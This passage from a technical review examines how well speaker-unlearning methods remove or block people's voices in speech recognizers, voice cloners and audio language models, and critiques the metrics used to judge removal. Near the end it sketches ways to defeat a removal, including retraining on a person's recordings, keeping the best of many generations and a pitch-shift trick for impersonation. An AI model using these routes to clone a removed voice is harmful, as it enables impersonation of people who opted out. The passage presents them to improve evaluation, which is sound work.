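| Random labels | 7.60% | 6.91% | 6.64% | 47.6 | 75.1 |
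| Bad teaching | 7.86% | 6.98% | 6.47% | 53.4 | 74.2 |
| SCRUB | 99.56% | 6.79% | 6.33% | 43.0 | 77.6 |
| DUCK | 8.90% | 7.07% | 6.96% | 58.9 | 74.9 |
| Dispersion loss | 9.55% | 7.60% | 7.30% | 52.6 | 74.8 |

The dispersion loss lowered the membership score for the five speakers from 60.1 to 52.6, almost exactly the gold model's 52.7, and the model still transcribed them. Gradient ascent, the negative gradient method that Kim and colleagues tried on VoiceBox, made nearly every word wrong for the five while everyone else's transcripts improved. The transcription loss covered only retained speakers, so nothing kept the model accurate on the five. That would suit a person who never wants to be transcribed, but it would make the model useless to them for dictation. Gradient ascent also failed to hide the five speakers, whose membership score rose to 64.4.

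The evidence for the dispersion loss is weaker than the match between 52.6 and 52.7 suggests. VCTK has roughly 400 sentences per speaker, so there are only about 200 held-back clips for the five people. If each clip counts once, chance alone could move a score by three or four points, and probably by more because clips of one person are not independent. The dispersion loss is therefore indistinguishable from bad teaching, which scored 53.4, and the drop from the original model's 60.1 amounts to only about 15 clips. The table's scores are also lower than the layer-6 accuracies (60.1 against 75 for the original model), and the paper doesn't explain how the two measurements differ.

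The WER column also suggests that some memory remains. The gold model made 2.15 more errors per hundred words on the five speakers than the original did, which is roughly how much training on their recordings had reduced errors. The dispersion loss raised their WER by 0.65 points, less than a third as much. Part of the shortfall may come from the 25 extra rounds of training, which lowered errors for other people too. But an attacker who measured transcription errors instead of hidden states might still find that the model does better on these five than it would if it had never trained on them.

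Such an attacker could also use a nonlinear classifier, since a linear one finds only membership signals that a flat boundary can separate. Weak classifiers have already made speech tokens look more anonymous than they were. In the early layers, the treated model scored slightly below both the original and the gold model. Ok and colleagues present this as a sign of thorough erasure, but the gold model is the standard, and someone might also detect a difference in that direction.

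The 95 retained speakers became easier to identify as training speakers. Their membership score rose from 70.4 to 74.8, compared with 69.8 in the gold model. Ordinary further training raised it only to 70.8, so the increase probably comes from the term that stabilizes their embeddings. Ok and colleagues treat a higher score for retained speakers as desirable because it shows that the removal was targeted. The speakers themselves may object to being easier to identify, particularly if the data came from a clinical study and membership reveals a diagnosis.

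These results concern five people who read prepared sentences into a good microphone. Memory of a voice may look different in a recognizer trained on phone calls. The method also does not address memory of particular recordings. *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models* (Liu, 2025) measured and removed that kind of memory in recognizers built on language models, using LibriSpeech.

### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

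The first benchmark for removing whole speakers' data from voice-assistant models came a year earlier. *Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) used models that classify the intent of a spoken command, such as setting an alarm, with data in English, Italian, German and French. The speakers to be forgotten each had at least 100 recordings and together supplied 2.5–5% of the data. The benchmark compared eight unlearning methods with a model retrained without those speakers.

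Koudounas and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: how close the model's task performance is to the retrained model's, how close its membership score is, and how much time the method saves. Gradient ascent came first in nine of ten settings. The table shows five of the ten. The membership score is the attack's accuracy, and the task score is an F1 score, which reaches 1 when the model gets every intent right.

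| Data and encoder | Membership, original | Membership, retrained | Membership, after removal | Task score, original | Task score, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, simple commands, wav2vec 2.0 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| English, varied commands, wav2vec 2.0 | 62.8% | 50.6% | 60.4% | 0.689 | 0.695 |
| Italian, XLS-R 53 | 61.5% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.778 | 0.590 |
| German, XLS-R 53 | 62.2% | 49.3% | 58.7% | 0.778 | 0.764 |
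| French, XLS-R 53 | 63.5% | 52.0% | 61.7% | 0.756 | 0.768 |

With simple commands, there was almost nothing to forget. On the varied English, German and French data, the top-ranked method closed between a sixth and about a quarter of the gap to the retrained model. It ranked first because of its speed, which was up to 1,748 times that of retraining. The Italian model came closer to forgetting, but its task score fell from 0.778 to 0.590. A company that chose its method by the combined ranking could therefore leave most of the speaker's trace in the model and still report the best available result.

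Removing too much also exposes people, because an attacker can easily recognize the speakers on whom a model fails completely. A variant that combines the negative gradient with further training cut one Italian model's score to 0.001 on the speakers it was meant to forget, and the attack's accuracy on them rose from 63.2% to 93.2%.

Removal was much less effective after longer training. Koudounas and colleagues trained the varied-commands model for different periods and then applied the same removal. After 11 passes through the data, removal brought the attack to 48.0%, close to the retrained model's 49.2%. After 60 passes, removal lowered the attack only from 62.8% to 61.1%, while the retrained model was at 50.6%. They suggest that long training makes speaker-specific patterns harder to remove. But the model with 11 passes scored 0.499 on its task and the one with 60 scored 0.696, so easier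 removal came with much worse task performance.

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, tested keyword detection and speaker identification, in which the model picks the speaker from a list of 1,211 celebrities. They averaged results over seven versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. When they tried to remove whole speakers, random labelling best separated the speakers to be removed (the forget speakers) from those to be retained. It lowered accuracy on the forget speakers from 85.6% to 40.9%, but also lowered accuracy on retained speakers from 87.3% to 52.7%. Gradient ascent left the model able to identify hardly anyone. Weighting clips by how difficult they were for the model cut one forget score from 44.7% to 17.3%, but the paper doesn't report the matching figure for retained speakers.

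Newer methods do much better on this kind of test. *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) finds the main directions in which training on the speakers to be removed moves the weights, discards the part shared with retained speakers, and subtracts the rest from the model. Its best version also changes only the layers whose weights move most. In a HuBERT model fine-tuned to identify speakers, the share of clips with the right person among the top five guesses fell from 73.1% to 11.3% for removed speakers, and only from 73.4% to 69.4% for the rest. In the audio language model Qwen3-Omni, it fell from 87.1% to 16.4% for removed speakers and from 87.4% to 83.3% for the rest.

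These scores measure whether the model still gives the right name from a list. A developer could get a perfect score by deleting the person's entry from the list while leaving her traces in the encoder untouched. Without a retrained model for comparison, the tests can't distinguish this from removing the traces.

Chance accuracy on the removed clips is the wrong target when the aim is to remove single recordings. Cheng and Amiri set this target, and Lizzo and Heck follow their protocol. But if Moen withdraws one clip and leaves the others, a model retrained without it would still recognize her in that clip, just as it would in any new one. Lizzo and Heck's HuBERT model was right on 84.4% of the clips to be removed and 84.1% of the test set, so by this measure there was little to remove. Their method lowered accuracy on the removed clips to 16.7%, far below what exact retraining would produce.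 On keyword detection, Cheng and Amiri count 95.1% accuracy on removed clips as a failure, though the original model scored 96.1% on unseen test clips.

### Refusing to transcribe one person

In the second kind of request, that failure is the goal. In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of the smallest Whisper model so that it could no longer transcribe a chosen audiobook reader. They assumed that the developer no longer has most of the original training data, as is usual for anyone who downloads a model, and used a tenth of the remaining recordings to preserve the model's accuracy on other speakers.

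Their method, OrthoGrad, computes the change in the weights that would make the model worse on the chosen reader. It then removes any part of that change that would affect a batch of retained recordings:

g⊥ = g − Σᵢ ⟨g, qᵢ⟩ qᵢ

Here g is the reader's gradient, and the qᵢ are perpendicular directions that span the gradients of the individual retained recordings. CORTIS uses the same kind of projection in voice cloners to protect earlier removals. Most rival methods use only the average gradient of the retained recordings, but a change that leaves the average alone can still harm particular recordings. When the method used only the average, it was unstable, and the WER on new clips of the reader was about 64%, varying widely between readers. The full method also adds a small step that improves the model on retained recordings.

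| Method | WER, new clips of the reader | WER, other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 10.06% | 11.08% |
| NegGrad+ | 94.89% | 85.90% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 100% |
| GDR-GMA | 94.76% | 32.52% |
| OrthoGrad | 98.53% | 13.98% |

Each figure is an average over five readers, removed one at a time. OrthoGrad made the model useless for the chosen reader and raised everyone else's WER by 2.9 points, a relative increase of about a quarter. The averages don't show whether WER rose more for people who sound like the reader. If ten people asked to be removed, the losses in performance could add up, as they did when Kim, Kang and colleagues removed several voices from VoiceBox in sequence.

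Changing the weights doesn't suit meetings well, though, because the company would have to do it before the call. The method in *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Yan and Le, 2026) instead takes a list of people to leave out along with the recording. The transcript still shows when a person on the list spoke, so readers don't mistake omitted speech for silence.

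They built on the recognizer that Huo, Shao and Zhang (2026), in *TagSpeech*, designed to write down who said what and when. It sends a language model two streams of vectors, one for the words and one for the speaker. Su and colleagues froze it and added a small network, a gate, between the streams. Suppose Moen has opted out and supplied five voice samples of three to eight seconds. The system averages them into one embedding. For each slice of the meeting, the gate compares the speaker stream with that embedding and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely Moen is to be talking. The higher the score, the more the gate suppresses the word stream at that moment. The speaker stream passes through unchanged. (The published formula multiplies the word vectors by the score itself, which would suppress everyone but Moen, so the intended factor is presumably one minus the score.)

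Only the gate needs training. In half the training examples, Su and colleagues picked people in the recording and deleted their words from the correct transcript. They left the other transcripts unchanged, so the gate also learned to make no change. The trained gate works for new people without further training.

They tested it on English and Mandarin meetings recorded with distant microphones. A quarter of the test speakers had opted out, and none of the test speakers were in the gate's training data. Leakage is the share of the opted-out speakers' words (characters in Mandarin) that appear in the right order anywhere in the transcript, even under another speaker's name.

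| Part of the meetings | Leakage, English | Leakage, Mandarin | Errors on others, English | Errors on others, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who opted out | 86.0% → 48.1% | 89.0% → 16.9% | – | – |
| Both groups, with overlap | 67.4% → 48.2% | 64.7% → 33.3% | 62.7% → 65.6% | 56.9% → 65.5% |
| Only the other speakers | – | – | 36.7% → 37.0% | 45.7% → 45.6% |
| All segments | 72.3% → 48.2% | 73.6% → 27.3% | 48.9% → 50.1% | 49.1% → 51.4% |

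In English, two thirds of the words that leaked before removal still leak afterward. Some matches could be common words that others also said, but counting rare words gives a similar result, with leakage falling from 67.0% to 41.6%. Mandarin speakers were much better protected, with 27.3% leakage, but a participant who thinks she has opted out would still find about a quarter of what she said in the meeting minutes.

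When people talk at once, the gate can't suppress one voice without suppressing the other, because it acts on moments in time. In segments with overlap, errors on the other speakers rose by 2.9 points in English and 8.6 in Mandarin. These segments made up 44% of the English test time and 34% of the Mandarin. In Mandarin segments where the two groups took turns without overlapping, errors on the other speakers rose from 18.6% to 45.7%. The gate may have also erased neighbouring speech, but there were only 15 such segments.

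Overlapping speech can't explain the leakage when an opted-out person speaks alone. Su and colleagues suggest that enough information still reaches the frozen language model to cause it. That information could arrive through the speaker stream, which the gate leaves intact. In other systems, streams meant to carry only the voice have also carried words. The gate could also be missing some of Moen's speech, especially from a distant microphone. Measuring the gate's detection errors separately from the leakage would distinguish these explanations.

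Meeting software currently offers less. Microsoft Teams lets participants hide their names in captions and transcripts, but their words still appear. A company could also disguise only one participant's voice in the recording, as in *Target speaker anonymization in multi-speaker recordings* (2025). This would keep what Moen said and hide that she said it, provided her words don't identify her. It has the same difficulty with overlapping speech, because the system must first separate her voice from the others.

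### Ignoring people in the background

A phone assistant also picks up strangers, who can't be expected to submit voice samples. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore define the person to ignore by their role as a bystander. Their benchmark, SH-Bench, has 200 test recordings with a main speaker in the foreground and a bystander in the background. Half are acted scenes in places such as gyms and waiting rooms, and half are mixtures of meeting recordings. Each recording has five multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander, all with an "I don't know" option.

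The model answers every question twice, once in general mode and once in selective mode. In general mode, it should answer all of them. In selective mode, the instructions describe the main speaker and tell the model to listen only to that person, so the right answer to any question about the bystander is "I don't know." The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four accuracies, which is low if any one of them is low.

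| Model | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.9% | 96.3% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.4% |
| Llama-Omni 2 | 95.7% | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 94.2% | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, fine-tuned | 97.4% | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |
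| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |

Llama-Omni 2 mostly answered "I don't know" about everyone, which made it seem to protect bystanders well. Before fine-tuning, the models that understood the bystander best tended to reveal the most about them. Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on about 75,000 questions, each paired with one instruction to answer and one to refuse if the question concerned the bystander. On open-ended questions about the bystander, refusals rose from 45% to 92% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 48% to 96% in Step-Audio.

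Fine-tuning also made the models better at understanding bystanders. In general mode, Step-Audio's accuracy on questions about the bystander rose from 54.7% to 81.0%, so fine-tuning makes the model more useful for eavesdropping if the user leaves out the privacy instruction. The fine-tuned models protect bystanders by refusing to answer, but the bystander's words are still in the models' hidden states. When Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option in selective mode, the fine-tuned Qwen model answered 55.4% of questions about the bystander correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Step-Audio scored 28.0%, close to guessing.

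The training recordings had one main speaker each, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the models may fail when there are more. Protecting people by their role is also less reliable than protecting them by a voice sample. In half the test recordings, the researchers made the bystander 10 decibels quieter than the main speaker, but if Moen sits closer to the phone than its owner does, the model may mistake her for the owner.

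## Checking that a removed speaker stays removed

A developer who claims to have removed Ingrid Moen from a voice-cloning model usually cites only a low speaker similarity (SIM) between her sample and the model's output. SIM is the wrong measure of whether the model has forgotten her recordings. To test that, the developer needs to compare the model with one that never trained on her, as Ok and colleagues did for a speech recognizer. SIM is relevant to whether the model can still imitate her, but it can be misleading in several ways.

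### Calibrating the similarity score

A SIM value is hard to interpret without scores from the same verifier on real recordings. With the verifier that Kim and colleagues used on VoiceBox, pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when both came from the same person and 0.09 when they came from different people, but scores varied widely. In 100 pairs of each kind, the middle half of scores ran from 0.57 to 0.76 for same-speaker pairs and from 0.02 to 0.17 for different-speaker pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues got their limits of 0.46 and 0.32 from another 200 pairs. A copy that scores 0.40 falls between those limits, so its score doesn't show whether the voice matches the original speaker.

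For StyleTTS2, Lertpetchpun and colleagues used their verifier's default threshold of 0.86. A copy scoring 0.60 would look like a stranger on that verifier's scale but like Moen on the other's, even though both verifiers build on the same speech encoder, WavLM. The default comes from example code on the model card for Microsoft's *wavlm base plus sv*, next to a comment that "the optimal threshold is dataset-dependent".

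A rough way to compare papers is to ask how much of the original model's similarity survives above the level of strangers:

share left = (SIM after removal − SIM of strangers) / (SIM of original model − SIM of strangers)

| Model and method | Original | Strangers | After removal | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), ten speakers | 0.708 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 13% |
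| VoiceBox trained on LibriTTS, TGU, ten speakers | 0.503 | 0.09 | 0.184 | 23% |
| F5-TTS, TGU, ten speakers | 0.657 | 0.106 | 0.510 | 73% |
| StyleTTS2, encoder-guided, one speaker | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 56% |
| StyleTTS2, encoder-guided, 100 speakers | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 71% |

These percentages are approximate. For F5-TTS, nobody published scores for real strangers, so the table uses the output of Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), which gave almost everyone a random voice. For StyleTTS2, it uses the score of the ideal filter, which always swaps in another person's sample. The percentages still show that removal was less complete in the VoiceBox model trained on LibriTTS, even though both VoiceBox models ended with nearly the same SIM. The LibriTTS model had copied the ten speakers less well to begin with, so it kept a larger share of that ability.

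Different speaker verifiers can give opposite results on the same speech, so a removal confirmed by only one verifier may not hold up under another. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well cloning systems reproduce queer and transgender voices, scored the same clones with three verifiers. For the system ZONOS, one verifier rated the clones of one group of speakers significantly closer to the originals than those of the other group, one rated them significantly further away, and one found no difference. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compared three synthesizers with four verifiers. Two verifiers consistently placed the same synthesizer furthest from the real speakers, while the other two found little difference among the three.

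Choosing the verifier with the lowest equal error rate (EER) doesn't solve this, because a verifier can be excellent at deciding whether two clips come from one person and poor at judging how alike two people sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers under 35 conditions and compared their scores with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. The rank correlation between a verifier's EER and its agreement with the listeners was only 0.07. Two verifiers with the same design and the same EER of 1.47% had correlations with the listeners' ratings of 0.11 and 0.41, because one had learned to sort clips into known speakers and the other to match a clip to the same speaker's other clips. If the worry is that a copied voice could fool Moen's family over the phone, people have to listen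 to the copies.

Listeners make mistakes too, especially with trained voices. Kato (2026), who studies voice actors, cites an experiment with 798 regular viewers of a virtual streamer.

Kato's *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* reports that 56% of viewers accepted a different speaker as the streamer they followed, and that they did worse than chance with two unfamiliar voices. Each viewer had only one trial per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

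### Two metrics made for removal

Kim and colleagues designed speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF) to catch a weakness of SIM, which can be low even if the model always alters a voice in the same reversible way. Spk-ZRF therefore asks whether the output is as random as speech the original model makes without any sample. For each test sentence *i*, a verifier computes one embedding for the modified model's output, given Moen's sample, and one for the original model's output, given only the text. A softmax turns each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, *p* and *q*. The metric compares them by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when they are identical:

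JSDᵢ = ½ KL(pᵢ ‖ mᵢ) + ½ KL(qᵢ ‖ mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½ (pᵢ + qᵢ)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSDᵢ

A score near 1 should mean that the sample no longer influences the voice, but the scores hardly vary. The original VoiceBox, which copied the ten forget speakers almost perfectly, scored 0.846 on them, and TGU scored 0.871. The KL method, whose output was mostly noise, had the lowest score, 0.810.

One reason is that the metric compares each output with a single random voice. Two random voices differ, so even a perfect removal wouldn't score 1. The useful reference would be the score for two separate runs of the original model without a sample, which Kim and colleagues don't report.

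The comparison may also favor predictable voices, which it was meant to penalize. Suppose a voice were a single number, and the original model, given no sample, produced −1 or +1 at random. A modified model that did the same would match the original half the time and differ by 2 the other half, for an average squared difference of 2. A model that always produced 0 would have a squared difference of 1. JSD behaves roughly like a squared distance when *p* and *q* are similar, so a model that always used one average voice could score better than one that chose voices at random.

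When Lee and colleagues reran the methods on F5-TTS, the unmodified model scored 0.925 on the opted-out speakers, higher than TGU on VoiceBox. SGU scored highest, at 0.959, but had lost most of its ability to copy retained speakers. Lee and colleagues' own method, TruS, scored between 0.926 and 0.929 under four rules for choosing layers, while SIM ranged from 0.462 to 0.567.

Kim and colleagues also ask that spk-ZRF on retained speakers stay at the original model's level. This check flags SGU on F5-TTS, where the score rose from 0.908 to 0.935. It is misleading on VoiceBox, where SGU scored 0.860 for retained speakers, almost the same as the original's 0.857, although SGU's similarity to them had fallen by a fifth. Exact retraining, which barely affected cloning, scored 0.823. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) nevertheless describes a higher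 spk-ZRF as a sign that speech no longer preserves the forgotten identity. The metric is safer as a supplement to SIM and word error rate (WER).

Lertpetchpun and colleagues worried instead that a model that stops copying Moen might answer in the voice of someone else who also asked for removal. Their forget-set similarity (FSSIM) compares each output with the average embedding of each forget speaker except the one whose sample the model received. Avg-FSSIM is the mean of these similarities and Max-FSSIM is the highest, both averaged over all outputs. Neither metric is defined when there is only one forget speaker.

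| Method | Avg, 15 speakers | Max, 15 speakers | Avg, 100 speakers | Max, 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleTTS2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ideal filter | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The high maximum, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues take as evidence that worst-case identity leakage remains unsolved, is more likely due to crowding. Under this verifier, any ordinary voice will have a close neighbour among 14 others, and a closer one among 99. The ideal filter also scores 0.91, though it can't leak anything from the forget speaker's sample because it discards the sample and copies a retained speaker instead. In a test with 15 people from outside the training data, one method lowered the maximum to 0.81, but a recognizer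 then got 18% of the words in its speech wrong.

Max-FSSIM would be informative if it were compared with the same score for real recordings of retained speakers. Only a score above that baseline would suggest leakage.

### Repeating the removal on another model

After TGU, VoiceBox kept 13% of its similarity to the removed speaker above the level expected between strangers, and F5-TTS kept 73%. The two teams used different verifiers, so the raw scores of 0.169 and 0.510 can't be compared directly, but a difference in scale can't explain a gap this wide.

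VoiceBox and F5-TTS take in text differently, which may matter for TGU in particular. TGU relies on VoiceBox's timed transcript to line up the teacher's version of a sentence with Moen's recording, but F5-TTS receives plain text without timing. The teacher may then say the words at a different pace, so the hidden part of its version may not start at the point in the sentence where the visible part of Moen's clip ends. The small rise in WER on the opted-out speakers would fit this mismatch.

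Too little training is a less convincing explanation for TGU's result on F5-TTS. On VoiceBox, TGU suppresses the forget speakers early and spends most of the run restoring the retained voices, so stopping early would probably leave the forget speakers suppressed and the retained voices damaged. On F5-TTS, the retained voices were damaged, but the forget speakers were still recognizable.

Poorly suited settings could still explain TGU's weaker result on F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues adapted the code Kim and colleagues released but describe no search for settings that suit F5-TTS, and they were testing TGU as a rival to their own method. The replication that came closest to the original result, with a SIM of 0.164 for one speaker, also used VoiceBox, and its team overlaps with the original one. StyleTTS2 offers some independent evidence, since the adapted method left more than half of the similarity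 there too, but the researchers retrained only one module.

Until the cause is known, a result on one model is weak evidence about another. A company that cites the VoiceBox figures for its own product should rerun the test on the version it sells.

### People who sound alike

After Moen is removed, the model should still be able to copy people who sound like her. In Kim and colleagues' test with retained speakers who sounded moderately like a forget speaker, TGU copied them almost as well as the original model had. Copies also tended to be better when a retained speaker's voice was closer to a forgotten one, but the correlation was weak (0.14). The model therefore didn't seem to confuse the two groups.

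An average over retained speakers can hide one whose voice the model no longer copies. A better test would report the result separately for each retained speaker who sounds like the removed one, and include relatives or impersonators.

Kato shows how hard it can be to tell speakers apart, using recordings of 1,168 Japanese professional voice actors. The best combination of verifiers named the wrong actor for 2.6% of short clips when choosing among 497 actors. The error was 13.0% when the verifiers could compare a clip only with recordings from other sessions. Recalibrating the scores and reordering the candidates with several statistical models lowered the error but did not eliminate it. Much of the difficulty comes from the actors' range, because one person may narrate, hold a conversation and play a cartoon character. A control group of professional speakers reading neutrally produced no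 errors after the same processing.

Kato then cloned actors' voices and checked whether a verifier would trace each clone to the right person, using the threshold at which it made equal numbers of both errors on real speech:

| Test | General English verifier | Verifier trained on Japanese voice actors |
|---|---|---|
| Clones of listed actors that it failed to match to them | 32% | 18% |
| Clones of listed actors that it attributed to someone else | 19% | 1.5% |
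| Clones of unlisted people that it matched to a listed actor | 54% | 14% |
| Invented voices that it matched to a listed actor | 17% | 12% |

The clones in the first three rows come from one voice converter, Seed-VC. A stricter threshold cut the English verifier's false attributions from 19% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of clones the verifier recognized from 68% to 14%.

The missed clones matter for judging a removal. Kato found that synthetic speech occupies a somewhat different region of the embedding space from real speech, so a copy can score below a threshold set on real recordings and still carry Moen's identity. The developer should also report the scores of the unmodified model's copies. On VoiceBox these averaged 0.708, above the 0.66 for real pairs, so this problem probably didn't affect Kim and colleagues' results much.

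The invented voices matter for TGU because it replaces Moen's voice with one the model makes up. Some invented voices will resemble real people who were never asked for permission. Kato tested only 60 invented voices, and the two verifiers never flagged the same one, so many of the matches may reflect verifier error more than real resemblance.

### Trying to bring the voice back

If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train them further. Kim and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains the TGU model on recordings of all ten forget speakers:

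| Model | Recordings per forget speaker | SIM, forget speakers | SIM, other speakers | WER, other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | – | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| TGU | – | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |
| TGU, trained further | 15 minutes | 0.735 | 0.303 | 4.2% |
| TGU, trained further | 1 minute | 0.162 | 0.226 | 4.6% |

After an attack using 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten removed speakers, the model copied their voices better than it had before the removal, but it lost most of its ability to copy anyone else. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not a true recovery, because the attacker has built an ordinary synthesizer for ten people and could have done the same with any other synthesizer. The attack failed with one minute of audio per speaker, and they conclude that using this attack to clone someone from a short sample isn't feasible.

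Their argument holds if the question is whether the attacker recovered the original model. Moen wants to know whether someone can produce her voice, and a SIM of 0.735 shows that they can. The model has become bad at copying strangers, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants to impersonate her. After TGU, an impersonator needs 15 minutes of recordings and a training run, where a three-second sample used to be enough. An audiobook reader's recordings are easy to find, so the training run is the only real obstacle.

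Testing whether the model still holds something of her also requires a control that Kim and colleagues didn't run, in which a model that had never trained on her gets the same 15 minutes. If the TGU model learned her voice in fewer steps than that model, the removal would have hidden her voice without erasing it.

The one-minute result is weaker evidence than it seems. That training ruined the model's ability to copy anyone's voice, including the voices of speakers it was never trained to forget, so the attack may have failed because it was poorly designed. A more careful attacker would mix in recordings of other people to preserve the model's general ability to copy voices.

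One result suggests that this could work. On VoiceBox, removing a second person with TGU revived the first person's voice, even though the training included none of her recordings. An attacker could try the same with public audiobooks and then supply three seconds of Moen's speech. CORTIS prevented the revival during further removals, but Kim, Kang and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate attempts to undo a removal. *ROVER*, a method for removing identities from image generators, does aim to resist such relearning attacks.

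An attacker may not need to do any training, because the same sample and text give a different result each time. An impersonator can generate a hundred clips and keep the best. After three removals with CORTIS, the first speaker's copies scored 0.172 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.080. If that standard deviation describes individual clips and their scores follow a bell curve, about 3% would exceed 0.32, the top of the range for strangers, and almost none would reach 0.46. So the average looks safe here, but a removal with a higher average or a wider spread might not be safe.

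### A checklist, and what remains untested

Someone judging a removal claim can ask the developer for the following:

1. The ability that the developer claims to have removed, and for a claim about memory, a comparison with a model that never trained on the speaker.
2. SIM from at least two verifiers, with scores for real pairs of the same person, real pairs of strangers and the unmodified model's copies.
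3. Ratings from listeners, preferably some who know the voice.
4. SIM and WER for retained speakers beside every forgetting score, with separate results for people who sound like the removed speaker.
5. The closest copies out of many attempts, as well as the average.
6. Results on the model version in use, across the settings that users can change, and again after each update or later removal.
7. Recovery attempts with the speaker's own recordings and with other people's, next to the same attempts on a model that never trained on her.
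8. An account of who still holds the original weights. A provider that keeps them as the teacher for its next TGU request still has a model that copies her.

None of the four studies that removed or blocked a cloned voice covers the whole list. Kim, Kang and colleagues name further training, unusual prompts and direct changes to a model's activations as attacks they did not address. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave recovery attempts, other verifiers and human listeners to future work. The removed speakers were mostly audiobook readers, so close relatives, impersonators and professional voice actors are also missing from the tests.

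Another attack is simple and needs no access to the weights. An impersonator could raise the pitch of Moen's sample until the model no longer treats it as hers, have the model copy the altered voice, and lower the pitch of the result. Kim and colleagues guarded against a reversible change in the output, but they report no test in which the attacker changes the input.
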